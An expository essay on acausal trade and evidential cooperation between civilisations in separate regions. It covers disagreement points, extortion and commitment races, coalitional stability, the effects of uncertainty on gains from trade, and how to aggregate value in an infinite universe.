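The Nash bargaining solution measures each party's gain from the disagreement point, the payoffs that result if there is no compromise. For Alice and Bob these were 10 and 3.16, because we assumed that each would otherwise serve only their own goal. Now suppose Alice habitually puts 1 unit into Bob's goal and would do so even without a compromise. The disagreement point is then 9 for Alice and 4.58 for Bob, and the Nash solution gives them 9.4 and 4.7, compared with 11.3 and 3.8 before. Alice's 9.4 is less than the 10 she could have had by dropping the habit and not trading.

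People who negotiate face to face have some idea of what will happen if one of them walks out, and that is their fallback. Agents in separate regions hold no talks that could fail. Each acts on its beliefs about the others, so Treutlein finds it unclear what the outcome without a compromise should be. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* concedes that agents may differ considerably on what counts as doing nothing. In response, it proposes a general commitment to benefit the combined values of the agents one cooperates with. This doesn't settle the fallback, because combining values requires weights, and under the Nash solution the weights depend on the fallback.

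The obvious candidate for the fallback outcome is that each party pursues its own goals, as it would if it thought its choice was independent of the others'. If values add up across regions, there is only one such outcome, apart from ties.

Armstrong (2016) illustrates in *Extortion and trade negotiations* that people on Earth often disagree about defaults. When a company wants to cut wages, the union may take the usual pay as the default, while the managers start from the need to stay profitable. In another of his examples, two people will both die unless they trade food for water. It is hard to say whether "both die" is their default, since neither would let it happen. Armstrong thinks that having some default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is. Distant parties never find out which default the others chose, so they need one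 that each can identify alone, which favours the simple candidate.

### Nash's threat point

In 1953 Nash proposed a different fallback. Each player chooses in advance what it will do if there is no agreement, knowing that the bargain will start from there. The threat point is a combination of these choices in which no player can get a better final bargain by changing its own choice. A player may therefore choose something that is bad for itself if it is much worse for the other player.

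In the original case, threats make no difference to Alice and Bob. When Alice serves only her own goal, she already contributes nothing to Bob's, and destroying her own resources would weaken only her own position. Threats matter when one party can leave another worse off than it would by pursuing only its own goal.

The following game adapts one of Treutlein's examples, with one payoff changed so that each payoff is the sum of the two regions' contributions. The change doesn't affect the result. A wants less suffering and B wants more art. Each can use its resources for its own goal or help the other. B can also create suffering in its own region. The table gives A's payoff first.

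| | B keeps | B helps | B creates suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | −3, 2 |
| **A helps** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 | −4, 4 |

Each party does best for itself by keeping, whatever the other does. If both would keep without a compromise, the Nash solution starts from a payoff of 3 for each. Under that solution both help, and each gets 4.

The threat point is the outcome in which A keeps and B creates suffering. Compared with keeping, creating suffering costs B 1 unit and A 6. A can't improve its position by switching to help, since that would lower its own fallback and raise B's. From a fallback of −3 and 2, the Nash solution is for A always to help and for B to help with a probability of one quarter. A then gets 2.5 and B gets 4.75. A would have had 3 if the two had never traded. (Treutlein prints this outcome as 5.5 and 2.75, which are the gains over the threat point.)

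Nash supported the threat point with axioms, one of which requires that taking options away from a player never makes that player better off. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post in Diffractor's series on bargaining, attributes the same problem in the cooperative-competitive value to an assumption of this kind. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver whose car came without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If someone fits a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that she sometimes swerve too, so the extra option makes her worse off. It may be reasonable to swerve for a driver who can't steer, but it doesn't follow that you should swerve for one who can.

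Diffractor gives the example of an act that I don't care about but that you would pay \$1,000 to avoid. If the rule uses threat-based fallbacks, having that option lets me demand \$500 from you. The suggested remedy is a fallback in which each player's act is its best response to the others' acts, so that each player would want to carry out its act if negotiations failed. Diffractor worries that a game may have many such fallbacks. Between regions with additive values, this problem mostly disappears because each party has one best act for its own goals, and the remedy gives the same fallback as the simple candidate.

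### Who can be hurt

A could not threaten B in the same way. If B's utility just counts art, the worst A can do is make none, which it does anyway when it keeps its resources. Armstrong says a utility has a negative side if someone in a disconnected region can lower it. He holds that only such utilities are vulnerable to extortion, although any party can end up with a poor share of the gains. A goal of reducing suffering has a negative side, because anyone anywhere can create more suffering. A rule that starts from the threat point would therefore tend to favour art lovers over suffering reducers, whatever resources they had.

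Armstrong also calls two utilities opposed if each party would prefer the other to do nothing rather than maximise any weighted mix of the two. For example, one agent might want more green things in the universe and the other fewer. It must be possible for others to lower at least one of the two utilities, since a party whose utility nobody can lower has no reason to prefer that others do nothing. Parties with opposed utilities may still trade, but they may have nothing to offer each other except restraint.

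It can be hard to tell extortion from tough negotiation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which two people each have \$10,000. One has a button that would destroy all of the other's money but would cost her \$500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her \$1,000.

| | She has | He has |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | \$10,000 | \$10,000 |
| He pays | \$11,000 | \$9,000 |
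| He refuses and she presses the button | \$9,500 | \$0 |

This meets all of Armstrong's conditions for extortion. She does best if he pays, and he would rather she had never made the threat. Carrying out the threat would hurt her and leave him worse off than the default. The last condition separates extortion from an ordinary threat to walk away from a deal, which only returns both sides to where they began. If the two bargained from the threat point and split the gain from avoiding it equally, she could demand \$4,750, far more than she asks for.

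*Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* distinguishes extortion from a demand backed by a threat to refuse a deal, and argues that extortion is much more powerful because its default is different. Alice can refuse every deal that gives her less than 12, but her refusal can at worst leave Bob with 3.16. With extortion, by contrast, B can push A from 3 down to −3.

### Racing to commit

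Alice's refusal could still benefit her if Bob learns of it before he has settled his own position. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes what happens when every party realizes this. It considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their current options came about. Such agents make threats whenever they expect the victim to yield, and give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do.

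The race depends on whether an agent commits before or after it learns of another's commitment, not on clock time. An agent can learn of a commitment by working out what the other agent would decide, so even agents in separate regions can race. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining makes the race more intense. Other agents base their decisions on predictions of your thoughts, so you can't bluff. And if you think longer before committing, you may discover someone else's commitment and find that your best option is to submit.

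All the agents would benefit if everyone thought carefully before committing, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little, and two early commitments can be incompatible. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up at war. Agents in separate regions couldn't fight, but they could refuse to trade, or harm each other's goals in their own regions. For Alice and Bob, the two solutions differ by at most 0.35 for her and 0.18 for him, so they would lose far more by refusing to compromise on the difference than either could gain.

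Intelligent agents might see this coming and choose a better commitment, but Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early works against the thinking that would help, though he isn't certain how serious the problem is. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent system could resist such influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and abandoned that argument, but still thought the proposed solution might work by preventing a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

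The race depends on agents predicting one another's particular commitments. A party that relies only on its similarity to others has a much vaguer idea of what they have decided, so it has fewer definite commitments to yield to. It could still be drawn into the race if it tries to improve its guesses by imagining how distant agents would bargain, as Treutlein recommends.

### Threats that nobody can send

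B can't tell A about its threat, so the threat can influence A only if A predicts it. If B creates suffering, A never finds out, and B has used part of its resources on something it doesn't want.

Treutlein gives several reasons to doubt that threats should set the fallback. A threat requires committing to something one would rather not do, and humans often can't make such commitments credibly. It also seems reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion, in which case they shouldn't measure their gains from an outcome chosen to coerce them. He finds it plausible that threats matter even less for ECL than for ordinary bargaining, though he leaves the question open.

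B has reason to be cautious about threatening A. Suppose B could otherwise count on the fair deal, which is worth 4 to it. Threatening gets B 4.75 if A yields, but 2 if A refuses and B carries out the threat, so B should threaten only if it is more than 73 per cent confident that A will yield. The similarity between their ways of reasoning doesn't provide that confidence. A suffering reducer is unlikely to adopt a rule that leaves her with 2.5 when she would have had 3 without trade, so B's decision to use the threat point is poor evidence that A will accept it.

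Treutlein allows, however, that threats could matter for the same reason that bargaining theory does, since agents who form their beliefs by imagining a negotiation may also imagine threats. He also proves that the Nash solution with a threat point is a dependency equilibrium. If A believes that B will create suffering whenever A doesn't help, A expects 2.5 from helping and −3 from keeping, so it helps. As with other dependency equilibria, the proof doesn't show that A ought to hold this belief.

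A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* gives another reason not to dismiss threats on the grounds that nobody would want to carry them out. If threatening looks like the best policy in advance, an updateless agent will carry out the threat even when doing so makes it worse off. The commenter's weaker argument is that if the fallback ignores threats, parties have an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining, so that what they want to do anyway is closer to the most effective threat.

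But an updateless victim can also choose a policy in advance. If A's policy is never to yield, and B can predict this, B loses by making the threat. Updatelessness doesn't determine which of them prevails, so they face the commitment race again. The case against threats is strongest for parties like us, who can neither predict distant agents in detail nor bind ourselves to harmful acts, and weaker for agents that can simulate one another.

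### Groups that could leave

So far we have assumed that either everyone accepts the compromise or no one does. But some parties might do better in a smaller bargain of their own. An outcome is in the core if no group could leave and guarantee each of its members more. Treutlein calls such outcomes coalitionally stable and shows that the Nash solution isn't always among them.

In his first example, there are three parties with additive values, who know one another's options:

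- Party 1 can produce 3 units for itself, 2.5 each for itself and party 2, or 2 for everyone.
- Party 2 has the same options, with the roles of parties 1 and 2 reversed.
- Party 3 can produce 3 for itself, or 0.5 for each of the other two.

If each party serves only itself, each gets 3. In the Nash solution, parties 1 and 2 work for everyone two thirds of the time and for each other the rest of the time, while party 3 keeps serving itself.

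| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Parties 1 and 2 leave | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Party 3 contributes nothing but gains twice as much as either of the others. Parties 1 and 2 can get 5 each by ignoring it, without relying on any threat. The threat point in this game is the same as the no-trade outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same defect, because it also gives party 3 the largest gain.

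If a compromise were unstable, the parties would also have to work out which groups to form. Twenty parties could form more than a million different groups of two or more, and the members of each would have to settle on the same one without communicating. The links between their choices may limit the possibilities. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* suggests that decision-making processes might form clusters, and that agents might have acausal influence only within their own cluster. In that case, no bargain would have included everyone to begin with.

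### What the outsiders do

Whether a group gains by leaving can depend on how the parties outside it respond. Treutlein considers three assumptions.

| What outsiders do | Is there always a stable outcome? |
|---|---|
| Whatever is worst for those who leave, including threats | Yes, if values are additive |
| The worst act for those who leave that could be part of a Pareto optimal arrangement for some group | Yes, if values are additive |
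| Pursue only their own goals | No |

Under the second assumption, outsiders may act alone or form any groups, but they don't waste anything merely to punish those who left. A group deciding whether to leave then assumes it will get the least it could from each outsider within those limits. Treutlein's proof uses a theorem Herbert Scarf published in 1967 and applies to a finite number of parties who know one another's values and options. Without additive values, the core can be empty even under the first assumption.

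His second example shows how the core can be empty if outsiders pursue their own goals. Parties 1 and 2 each have a private goal, and they also share a common goal. Party 3 benefits incidentally when parties 1 and 2 pursue their private goals.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pursues its own goal | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| A compromise among all three | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Parties 1 and 2 pursue their common goal | 8 | 8 | 5 |

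The compromise is better for everyone than no trade, but parties 1 and 2 can leave together and get 8 each. If party 3 assumes that the others will go back to their private goals when it leaves, it won't accept less than 15. No outcome satisfies all of them, because any outcome that parties 1 and 2 would have no reason to leave gives party 3 less than 10, even if they divided their gains unevenly.

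Party 3's expectation of 15 is unrealistic because it ignores that the others might cooperate without it. Under the second assumption, party 3 can count on only 5. The outcome in which parties 1 and 2 pursue their common goal is then stable, even though party 3 gets 10 units less than it would if nobody traded.

Treutlein requires that every party gain from the compromise, but in this example no stable compromise gives every party at least as much as it would have had if each had pursued only its own goals. He concludes that this simple fallback may be the wrong disagreement point.

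Treutlein proposes another fallback, which is the best each party can get by itself if every other party responds in the worst way that the second assumption allows. He presents this as a way to reach a stable solution without threats, but in both of his examples the Nash solution remains unstable. In the first, the fallback is still 3 for everyone, so nothing changes. In the second, the fallback is 5 for each party and the Nash solution moves to 7, 7 and 11, but parties 1 and 2 can still leave and get 8.

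Treutlein is right that the Nash solution is stable if the fallback is itself in the core, since nobody then gets less than they would in a stable outcome. But his proposed fallback doesn't have to be in the core, and in both examples it isn't, because parties 1 and 2 could do better together. His theorem does ensure that at least one stable outcome gives everyone at least as much as this fallback. He doesn't say how the parties should choose among stable outcomes.

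### Parties that contribute little

In the first example, every stable outcome gives party 3 exactly 3, the same as it gets without trade. Party 3 helps the others so inefficiently that they would lose by including it on any terms that benefit it. In the second example, party 3 can do nothing useful for the others, and it loses the side benefits it used to get. Nobody has threatened it, and nobody can push its utility below zero. Armstrong's criterion identifies parties that others can extort, but a party can also be vulnerable because it depends on what others happen to do for their own reasons.

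Contributing little to one particular partner doesn't have this effect by itself. In the ring of one-way help, no member can repay the one who helps it, yet no two members could do better by leaving together. Each member gives something valuable to another, so each is worth including.

These results also assume that the parties know their positions. Suppose instead that a party doesn't know its position, is equally likely to be in any of the three, and measures its payoffs on the same scale in each. It would then prefer that nobody leave. In the first example, it expects 4.78 from the Nash solution and 4.33 if parties 1 and 2 leave. In the second, it expects 9.67 from the compromise among all three, 8.33 from no trade, and 7 if parties 1 and 2 leave.

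An updateless party could therefore stay in a bargain even though it now knows it would gain by leaving. Oesterheld's warning about exclusion gives other parties a similar reason not to break away. If parties 1 and 2 left party 3 behind, that would be evidence that stronger parties elsewhere will do the same to them.

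## How much there is to gain when the other parties are uncertain

Parties 1 and 2 knew what party 3 wanted and could do, so they could work out that they would gain by leaving. A real civilisation can only assign probabilities to what parties in other regions want and can do, and what it should expect from a compromise depends heavily on those probabilities.

Treutlein models acausal trade as a Bayesian game, in which players are uncertain about one another but start with the same prior probability distribution. Each of the $n$ regions has one party, whose type is random and consists of its values and abilities. Each party learns only its own type and uses it to update its beliefs about the other regions.

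Suppose the only types are suffering reducers like A and art lovers like B. Any two regions have a 37.5 per cent chance of both holding suffering reducers, the same chance of both holding art lovers, and a 25 per cent chance of holding one of each. Before A knows its own type, it thinks any region is equally likely to hold either type. Once A learns that it is a suffering reducer, it thinks any other region has only a 25 per cent chance of holding an art lover. B reasons the same way and thinks suffering reducers are rarer.

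### What a party should expect

Suppose every party follows a plan $\alpha$, which tells each type what to do. A party of type $t$ then has an expected utility of

$$EU_t(\alpha) = u_{t,t}(\alpha_t) + (n-1)\sum_{t'} p(t'\mid t)\,u_{t',t}(\alpha_{t'}).$$

The first term is what the party contributes to its own values in its own region. The rest is what it expects the other $n-1$ regions to contribute. Here $p(t'\mid t)$ is the probability a party of type $t$ assigns to another region holding type $t'$, and $u_{t',t}(\alpha_{t'})$ is what such a region contributes to the party's values. The sum includes the party's own type because other regions may hold parties with the same values.

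The formula is this short because it assumes that values add up across regions and that the region a type occupies makes no difference, so all parties of the same type act alike.

If there are three regions and A assigns probability one half to each type in the other two, it expects two regions with suffering reducers, including its own, and one with an art lover. With 101 regions, it expects 51 with suffering reducers and 50 with art lovers. As $n$ grows, A's own region becomes a negligible part of the total, and only A's beliefs about the other regions matter.

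Treutlein warns that this may fail if there are as many types as regions. For example, a million regions might contain a million different sets of values. A would then expect only about one region of any particular type, and could no longer ignore its own region.

### When a compromise is worth joining

A party gains from a compromise if its expected utility is higher than it would be if everyone served only their own values. In a large world, the condition is

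$$\sum_{t'\neq t} p(t'\mid t)\,g_{t'} > p(t\mid t)\,c.$$

Here $g_{t'}$ is what the party gains when a region of type $t'$ compromises, and $c$ is what it loses when a region of its own type does. (The summary of Treutlein's report prints the left-hand side with its signs reversed, but the version in the body of the report is correct.)

In the opening example, if resources are split evenly, A's goal loses 2.9 in each region that holds a suffering reducer and gains 7.1 in each region that holds an art lover. The split is worthwhile for A only if A thinks that more than 29 per cent of other regions hold art lovers. If A thinks there are fewer, it needs a compromise in which everyone gives less.

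The condition multiplies each type's help by its probability, so a rare type that helps a lot can count as much as a common type that helps less. If A is certain that every region holds a suffering reducer, it has nobody to trade with.

### Square-root returns and the double decrease

How much should each party give if the two types are in mirror-image positions? Suppose every region has 1 unit of resources, and each goal gains the square root of what a region spends on it. Each party thinks that another region holds the other type with probability $p$. If everyone gives a share $x$ to the other type's goal, A's goal can expect, from each other region,

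$$(1-p)\sqrt{1-x} + p\sqrt{x}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sqrt{x}/\sqrt{1-x} = p/(1-p)$, so the best share is

$$x = \frac{p^2}{(1-p)^2+p^2}.$$

At that share, each region contributes an expected $\sqrt{(1-p)^2+p^2}$ to A's goal, compared with $1-p$ without trade. Because the positions are symmetric, this is also the Nash bargaining solution.

| Chance that another region holds the other type | Share to give | Gain over no trade |
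|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41.4% |
| 33% | 20% | 11.8% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

These percentages would be the same if each region had 100 units. They agree with Treutlein's formula for the same case, although he uses $p$ for the belief that another region holds one's *own* type. They apply to a world with many regions. With only three regions and a belief of one half, the gain is 11.8 per cent, because A's own region counts as much as either of the others.

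When $p$ is small, the gain is roughly $p^2/2$, so halving $p$ cuts the gain to about a quarter. Armstrong called this a "double decrease". A is less likely to have a trading partner in any given region, and any partner it has gives less because that partner has the same doubts about A.

His own example has two agents. An agent that raises the other's utility by $x$ loses $x^2/2$ of its own, so each further increase requires a larger sacrifice. If both are certain that the other exists, each raises the other's utility by 1 and loses one half, for an overall gain of one half. If each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other exists, each raises the other's utility by one half and loses one eighth. Each then expects to receive one quarter, for an overall expected gain of one eighth.

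A party known to be absent has a milder effect. If three agents are certain of one another, each gains 1 overall, and if one is missing, the other two gain one half each. The gain falls only in proportion to the number of partners, because the remaining agents have no reason to help each other less. Armstrong noted an exception when one act can serve several goals more efficiently than separate acts could, because losing a partner then also makes the remaining help less efficient.

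He also suggested that there might be so many potential agents that a lot of trade happens anyway. More regions do increase total trade. But if the proportions stay the same, they also increase what A's own type gives up, so in a large world the percentage gain hardly changes.

Under square-root returns, some trade is worthwhile however small $p$ is. If A gives 1 per cent of its resources to the other goal, its own goal loses only 0.5 per cent of what it would have had from that region, while the other goal gets 10 per cent of what it would have had from all of A's resources. Treutlein connects this with Robin Hanson's 2012 observation about "marginal charity", that someone who has already chosen what is best for themselves loses almost nothing by making a very small change in someone else's favour. But Treutlein also points out that the loss can grow so steeply after the first small step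 that hardly any trade is possible.

### Logarithmic returns and Paretotopia

The double decrease depends on the shape of the returns. Suppose each region now has 1,000 units, and a goal gains $\ln(1+r)$ from $r$ units, so that each doubling of a large budget adds about the same amount. If everyone gives $y$ units to the other type's goal, A's goal can expect

$$(1-p)\ln(1001-y)+p\ln(1+y)$$

from each other region. This is highest at $y = 1002p-1$, so the share a party gives is now almost equal to $p$. If $p$ is 10 per cent, each party gives 99 units. That is only a tenth of its resources, but it provides the other goal with two thirds of the utility that all 1,000 units would. With square-root returns, the best gift at the same probability provided just 11 per cent.

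Treutlein plots the gains for 100 units and for a billion. The table compares the results of his formula with the two cases above.

| Chance that another region holds the other type | Square root | Logarithm, 100 units | Logarithm, 1,000 units | Logarithm, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 80% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 22.5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3% | 5.9% | 9% |

As resources grow, the gain approaches $p/(1-p)$, the ratio of regions with the other type to regions with one's own. If a party with a billion units gives away half of them, it loses about 3 per cent of its utility in that region. Each region can therefore serve both goals almost as well as it could serve one alone, so A's goal does nearly as well in an art lover's region as in a suffering reducer's.

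With logarithmic returns, trade does stop completely when the other type is rare enough. With 1,000 units, the probability has to be above 1 in 1,002, since otherwise even the first unit does more for one's own goal. (Treutlein states the limit in terms of the belief in one's own type. His printed formula would put that limit at 1/1,002 here, but it should be 1 − 1/1,002.)

The percentages also depend on where each utility scale starts, which is arbitrary. Here a region that spends nothing on a goal contributes zero utility to it. The ratio between the absolute gains at two probabilities doesn't depend on this choice. When $p$ falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the absolute gain shrinks by a factor of 37 with square-root returns and by a factor of 7.5 with logarithmic returns and 1,000 units, so the contrast between the two cases doesn't come from the choice of zero.

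Treutlein takes the logarithmic case from Drexler's (2018) talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which is about how a huge expansion of productive capacity through AI could reduce conflict on Earth. Two parties share a stock of resources, and each values resources logarithmically. If the stock grows by 50 per cent and one party takes 90 per cent of the total, the other ends up worse off than before. If it grows a thousandfold, even a party left with 10 per cent is far better off. Drexler calls the range of outcomes in which everyone gains enormously "Paretotopia".

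Drexler argues that trying to grab everything is then a poor gamble. Suppose each party starts with half a unit, and the stock grows from 1 unit to 1,000. A fair half raises a party's utility by $\ln 1000$, or 6.9, and the whole stock raises it by 7.6. If a failed grab leaves the party where it started, it should try only if its chance of success is at least 91 per cent. With linear returns, a chance of about 50 per cent would be enough. His later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, adds that incentives change only if the parties understand these prospects in advance.

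His parties compete for the same resources and gain because the stock grows, whereas A and B can't take each other's resources, and trade doesn't increase what either of them has. The shape of the returns does carry over, and it makes reaching any deal much more important than getting the best possible share.

Neither curve is an estimate of what distant civilisations value. Someone who wants to reduce suffering and counts every being equally has diminishing returns only to the extent that the suffering that is easiest to relieve runs out.

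### Why different beliefs tax trade

Some of the losses in these tables come from disagreement about which type is rare. When $p$ is 25 per cent, A thinks art lovers hold a quarter of the other regions, and B thinks suffering reducers do. Each discounts what the other offers and so sees little reason to give.

If they agreed that one type was rare, they could gain much more. In the earlier example with prior probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, everyone has the same beliefs, and the returns have the same shape as in the square-root case here. The bargain in that example raises the common type's expected utility by about 23 per cent and the rare type's by about 55 per cent. Like A, the common type thinks that only a quarter of other regions hold its trading partners, yet it gains over four times as much as A does when A and B disagree, because the rare type expects help from three quarters of all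 regions and so is willing to give a lot in return.

Finnveden's condition for a deal can measure this cost. In a large world where all choices are perfectly linked, beliefs take the place of the links in his formula, and the first fraction becomes

$$\frac{p(B\mid A)\,p(A\mid B)}{p(A\mid A)\,p(B\mid B)}.$$

For each party, we can divide the share of other regions it believes hold the other type by the share it believes hold its own. If A and B have the same beliefs, these two ratios always multiply to 1, however rare one type may be. If each thinks that its own type holds three quarters of the other regions, they multiply to 1/9, and the product of the two gains from trade has to exceed 9 instead of 1, even if every choice is perfectly linked. In the example with paperclips and staples, the gains multiply to 6, so there would be no deal.

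Such disagreements are likely if parties treat their own values as evidence about others' values. A civilisation that began by treating every possible share of its own type as equally likely would come to expect that two thirds of civilisations are of its type. With square-root returns, it would then expect a gain of 11.8 per cent instead of 41.4 per cent. An updateless party, which would not revise its beliefs in this way, would avoid the loss. Treutlein lets each party revise its beliefs because he wants a model in which beliefs can differ.

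### The common prior

In Treutlein's model, A and B disagree only because each has learned its own type. They start out agreeing on the probability of every combination of types, which economists call a common prior. This prior is also common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Assuming a common prior lets A work out what B believes. A needs to know this because B's gain from a compromise depends on B's own beliefs about how many suffering reducers exist. Without a common prior, A could be right about what B wants and still badly misjudge what terms B would accept.

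The assumption that all parties start from the same prior beliefs is a strong one for civilisations that have never had contact. Two civilisations might have different theories of how life evolves, or might disagree, before seeing any evidence, about which values are likely. Even two parties with the same values and the same observations might then have different beliefs.

Suppose A thinks that a quarter of other regions hold art lovers, and assumes that art lovers believe the same about suffering reducers. With square-root returns, A and all the other suffering reducers give 10 per cent. But the art lovers, who started from a different prior, think that suffering reducers hold only a tenth of other regions. They assume that A's beliefs mirror theirs, and give 1.2 per cent. A's goal ends up 1.5 per cent worse off than without trade, by A's own estimate of how many art lovers there are. The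 art lovers gain 2.9 per cent by their own estimate.

With logarithmic returns and 1,000 units, the same misunderstanding does much less harm, because a gift much smaller than A expected still provides most of the benefit. A gains 18 per cent instead of the 22.5 per cent it expected, and the art lovers gain 7 per cent instead of 5.9.

Treutlein says that dropping the common prior could reduce the gains further or "completely break the analysis", and lists the assumption among the main problems for future work. One could give each party its own prior, or replace common knowledge with a weaker condition in which everyone is fairly confident of the facts, fairly confident that others are too, and so on. With either change, A would still not know which prior a distant civilisation has.

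### Doubt about how others reason

Some parties in other regions may reject superrationality, or reason so differently that A's choice is no evidence about theirs. As before, Treutlein treats the choices of such parties as independent of A's, though he doesn't think this is entirely realistic. A then multiplies the probability it assigns to each type by the chance that a party of that type reasons superrationally, and the condition for gain has the same form as before.

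If the doubt applies equally to both types, the terms of the deal don't change. Suppose the types are equally common, and 1 per cent of the parties of each type reason superrationally. With square-root returns, those parties should still split their resources evenly. But their compromise affects only 1 per cent of all regions, so A's goal gains 0.4 per cent overall, compared with 41 per cent if everyone took part. In a large enough world, a 0.4 per cent gain could still be enormous.

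Doubt also changes the terms of the trade when each side is less sure of the other type than of its own. If both sides agree that the two types are equally common, but each thinks that 90 per cent of its own type and 30 per cent of the other reason superrationally, the other type counts for only a third as much as its own. The best share to give then falls from 50 to 10 per cent, as it would if each side thought the other type held only a quarter of the other regions. Each side's overall gain is 4.9 per cent.

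## What changes if the universe is infinite

In a large world, the gains from trade depended on the proportions of suffering reducers and art lovers, and hardly at all on the number of regions. An infinite universe therefore seems to pose no problem for trade, and perhaps even to help it. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that such a universe would contain infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours, and infinitely many that differ from ours in each way physics allows. Of the kinds of universe large enough for acausal trade, Treutlein considers an infinite one the most likely.

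But to find a proportion, one divides by the number of regions, and it isn't obvious what this means when the number is infinite.

### Totals that never change

If infinitely many regions each gain one unit of utility, the total, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is infinite. If each gains two units instead, every region is better off, but standard arithmetic gives the same total, ∞.

Now suppose that suffering reducers and art lovers hold alternate regions, with the payoffs of the opening example and perfectly linked choices. A's goal gets:

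- 10 + 0 + 10 + 0 + … = ∞ if everyone keeps their resources
- 7.1 + 7.1 + 7.1 + 7.1 + … = ∞ if everyone shares

A therefore seems to have no reason to prefer either sharing or keeping. The compromise utility function has the same problem. With equal weights, each region contributes 10 to it if everyone keeps and 14.1 if everyone shares, but the total is infinite in both cases.

The problem also arises outside trade. Nick Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) points out that someone who can affect only a finite amount of good or bad apparently can't change the value of an infinite world. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2022) calls this "infinitarian paralysis". Linked choices differ because they affect infinitely many regions at once, an effect Bostrom calls class action. Oesterheld isn't sure whether this makes the problem harder or is a step towards solving it. Class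 action doesn't help A here, since changing every term in the series still leaves a total of ∞.

### Counting outwards from one point

One repair is to compare worlds over expanding volumes. A draws a sphere around itself, compares how well its goal is met inside the sphere if everyone shares and if everyone keeps, and then enlarges the sphere. Sharing is better if it is ahead in every sphere beyond a certain size. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a rule of this kind in 1997, and MacAskill and colleagues use it to extend their wager to an infinite universe.

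If a sphere contains $a$ regions with suffering reducers and $b$ with art lovers, sharing changes how much A's goal is achieved inside the sphere by $7.07b - 2.93a$. This change is positive if art lovers hold more than 29 per cent of the regions, the same threshold as in a large finite world. So this repair restores the proportions and the earlier results that depend only on them.

MacAskill and colleagues work through an easier case, comparing a world where you and all your duplicates save ten lives each with one where you all save one life each. No region does worse in the first world. Trade, however, sets back A's goal in infinitely many regions, so A needs to know the proportion of such regions, and there may not be one. For example, A could be surrounded by shells, each with ten times the volume of everything inside it, with art lovers holding 50 per cent and 10 per cent of the regions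 in alternate shells. As the sphere around A grows, their share would swing between about 47 and 13 per cent forever, and the rule would never produce an answer. Cosmologists don't expect anything like this, because matter appears to be evenly spread on the largest scales.

A and B also draw their spheres around different centres. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) considers a similar definition of how common something is in an infinite world, provided the limit exists and is the same from every starting point. Moving the centre a finite distance doesn't change the limit in flat space, but it can in negatively curved space, where most of a large sphere's volume lies near its surface. A and B could then disagree about which values are common, and so about the weights. Spheres in ordinary space also can't include other branches of the quantum wavefunction.

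*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) goes further by assigning sizes to infinite totals. Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include many different infinite ones. With his method, 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. In the alternating example, A's goal gets about 5ω if everyone keeps and 7.1ω if everyone shares, again a gain of 41 per cent.

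Ord's method also depends on the order of the terms. The series 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + … is ω lower than 1 + 2 + 3 + …, though they seem to differ only by an empty place at the start. Ord accepts this because subtracting one unit from every term of the second series also produces the first, and that must be a change for the worse. Some other sums have no definite value unless one chooses an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that nobody can fully specify. Civilisations without contact would have no way to settle on the same one. Ord also says his theory needs much more work before it applies to a realistic universe, where space has no privileged starting point.

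### Giving regions unequal weight

The totals stay finite if regions count for less and less. Suppose the regions in the alternating example have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, starting with a suffering reducer's region. Suffering reducers then have two thirds of the total weight. If everyone shares instead of keeping, A's goal rises from 6.7 to 7.1 and B's from 3.3 to 7.1.

This works well because both parties use the same weights. If each gives the most weight to its own region, each counts its own type's regions as two thirds of the total. This has the same effect as each believing that the other type holds only a third of other regions, and it cuts the gain from 41 to 11.8 per cent. If the weights fall faster, to 9/10, 9/100 and so on, an even split lowers each party's total from 9.1 to 7.1. MacAskill and colleagues likewise note that discounting by distance supports their wager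 only if the discount isn't too steep.

A measure that doesn't centre on any party would avoid this disagreement. One such proposal, UDASSA, gives more weight to whatever a shorter computer program can pick out. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* reports that several AI researchers appear to endorse UDASSA, but that the academic literature doesn't discuss it. UDASSA still makes some suffering count for less because of where it happens, which conflicts with the usual reason for caring about distant regions.

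### Adding up only the differences

A could instead avoid totals and add up the difference that sharing makes in each region. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) studies a rule like this for people's welfare, which we can apply to regions. One world is at least as good as another if the sum of the differences is zero or more, or grows towards positive infinity, whatever order we add them in.

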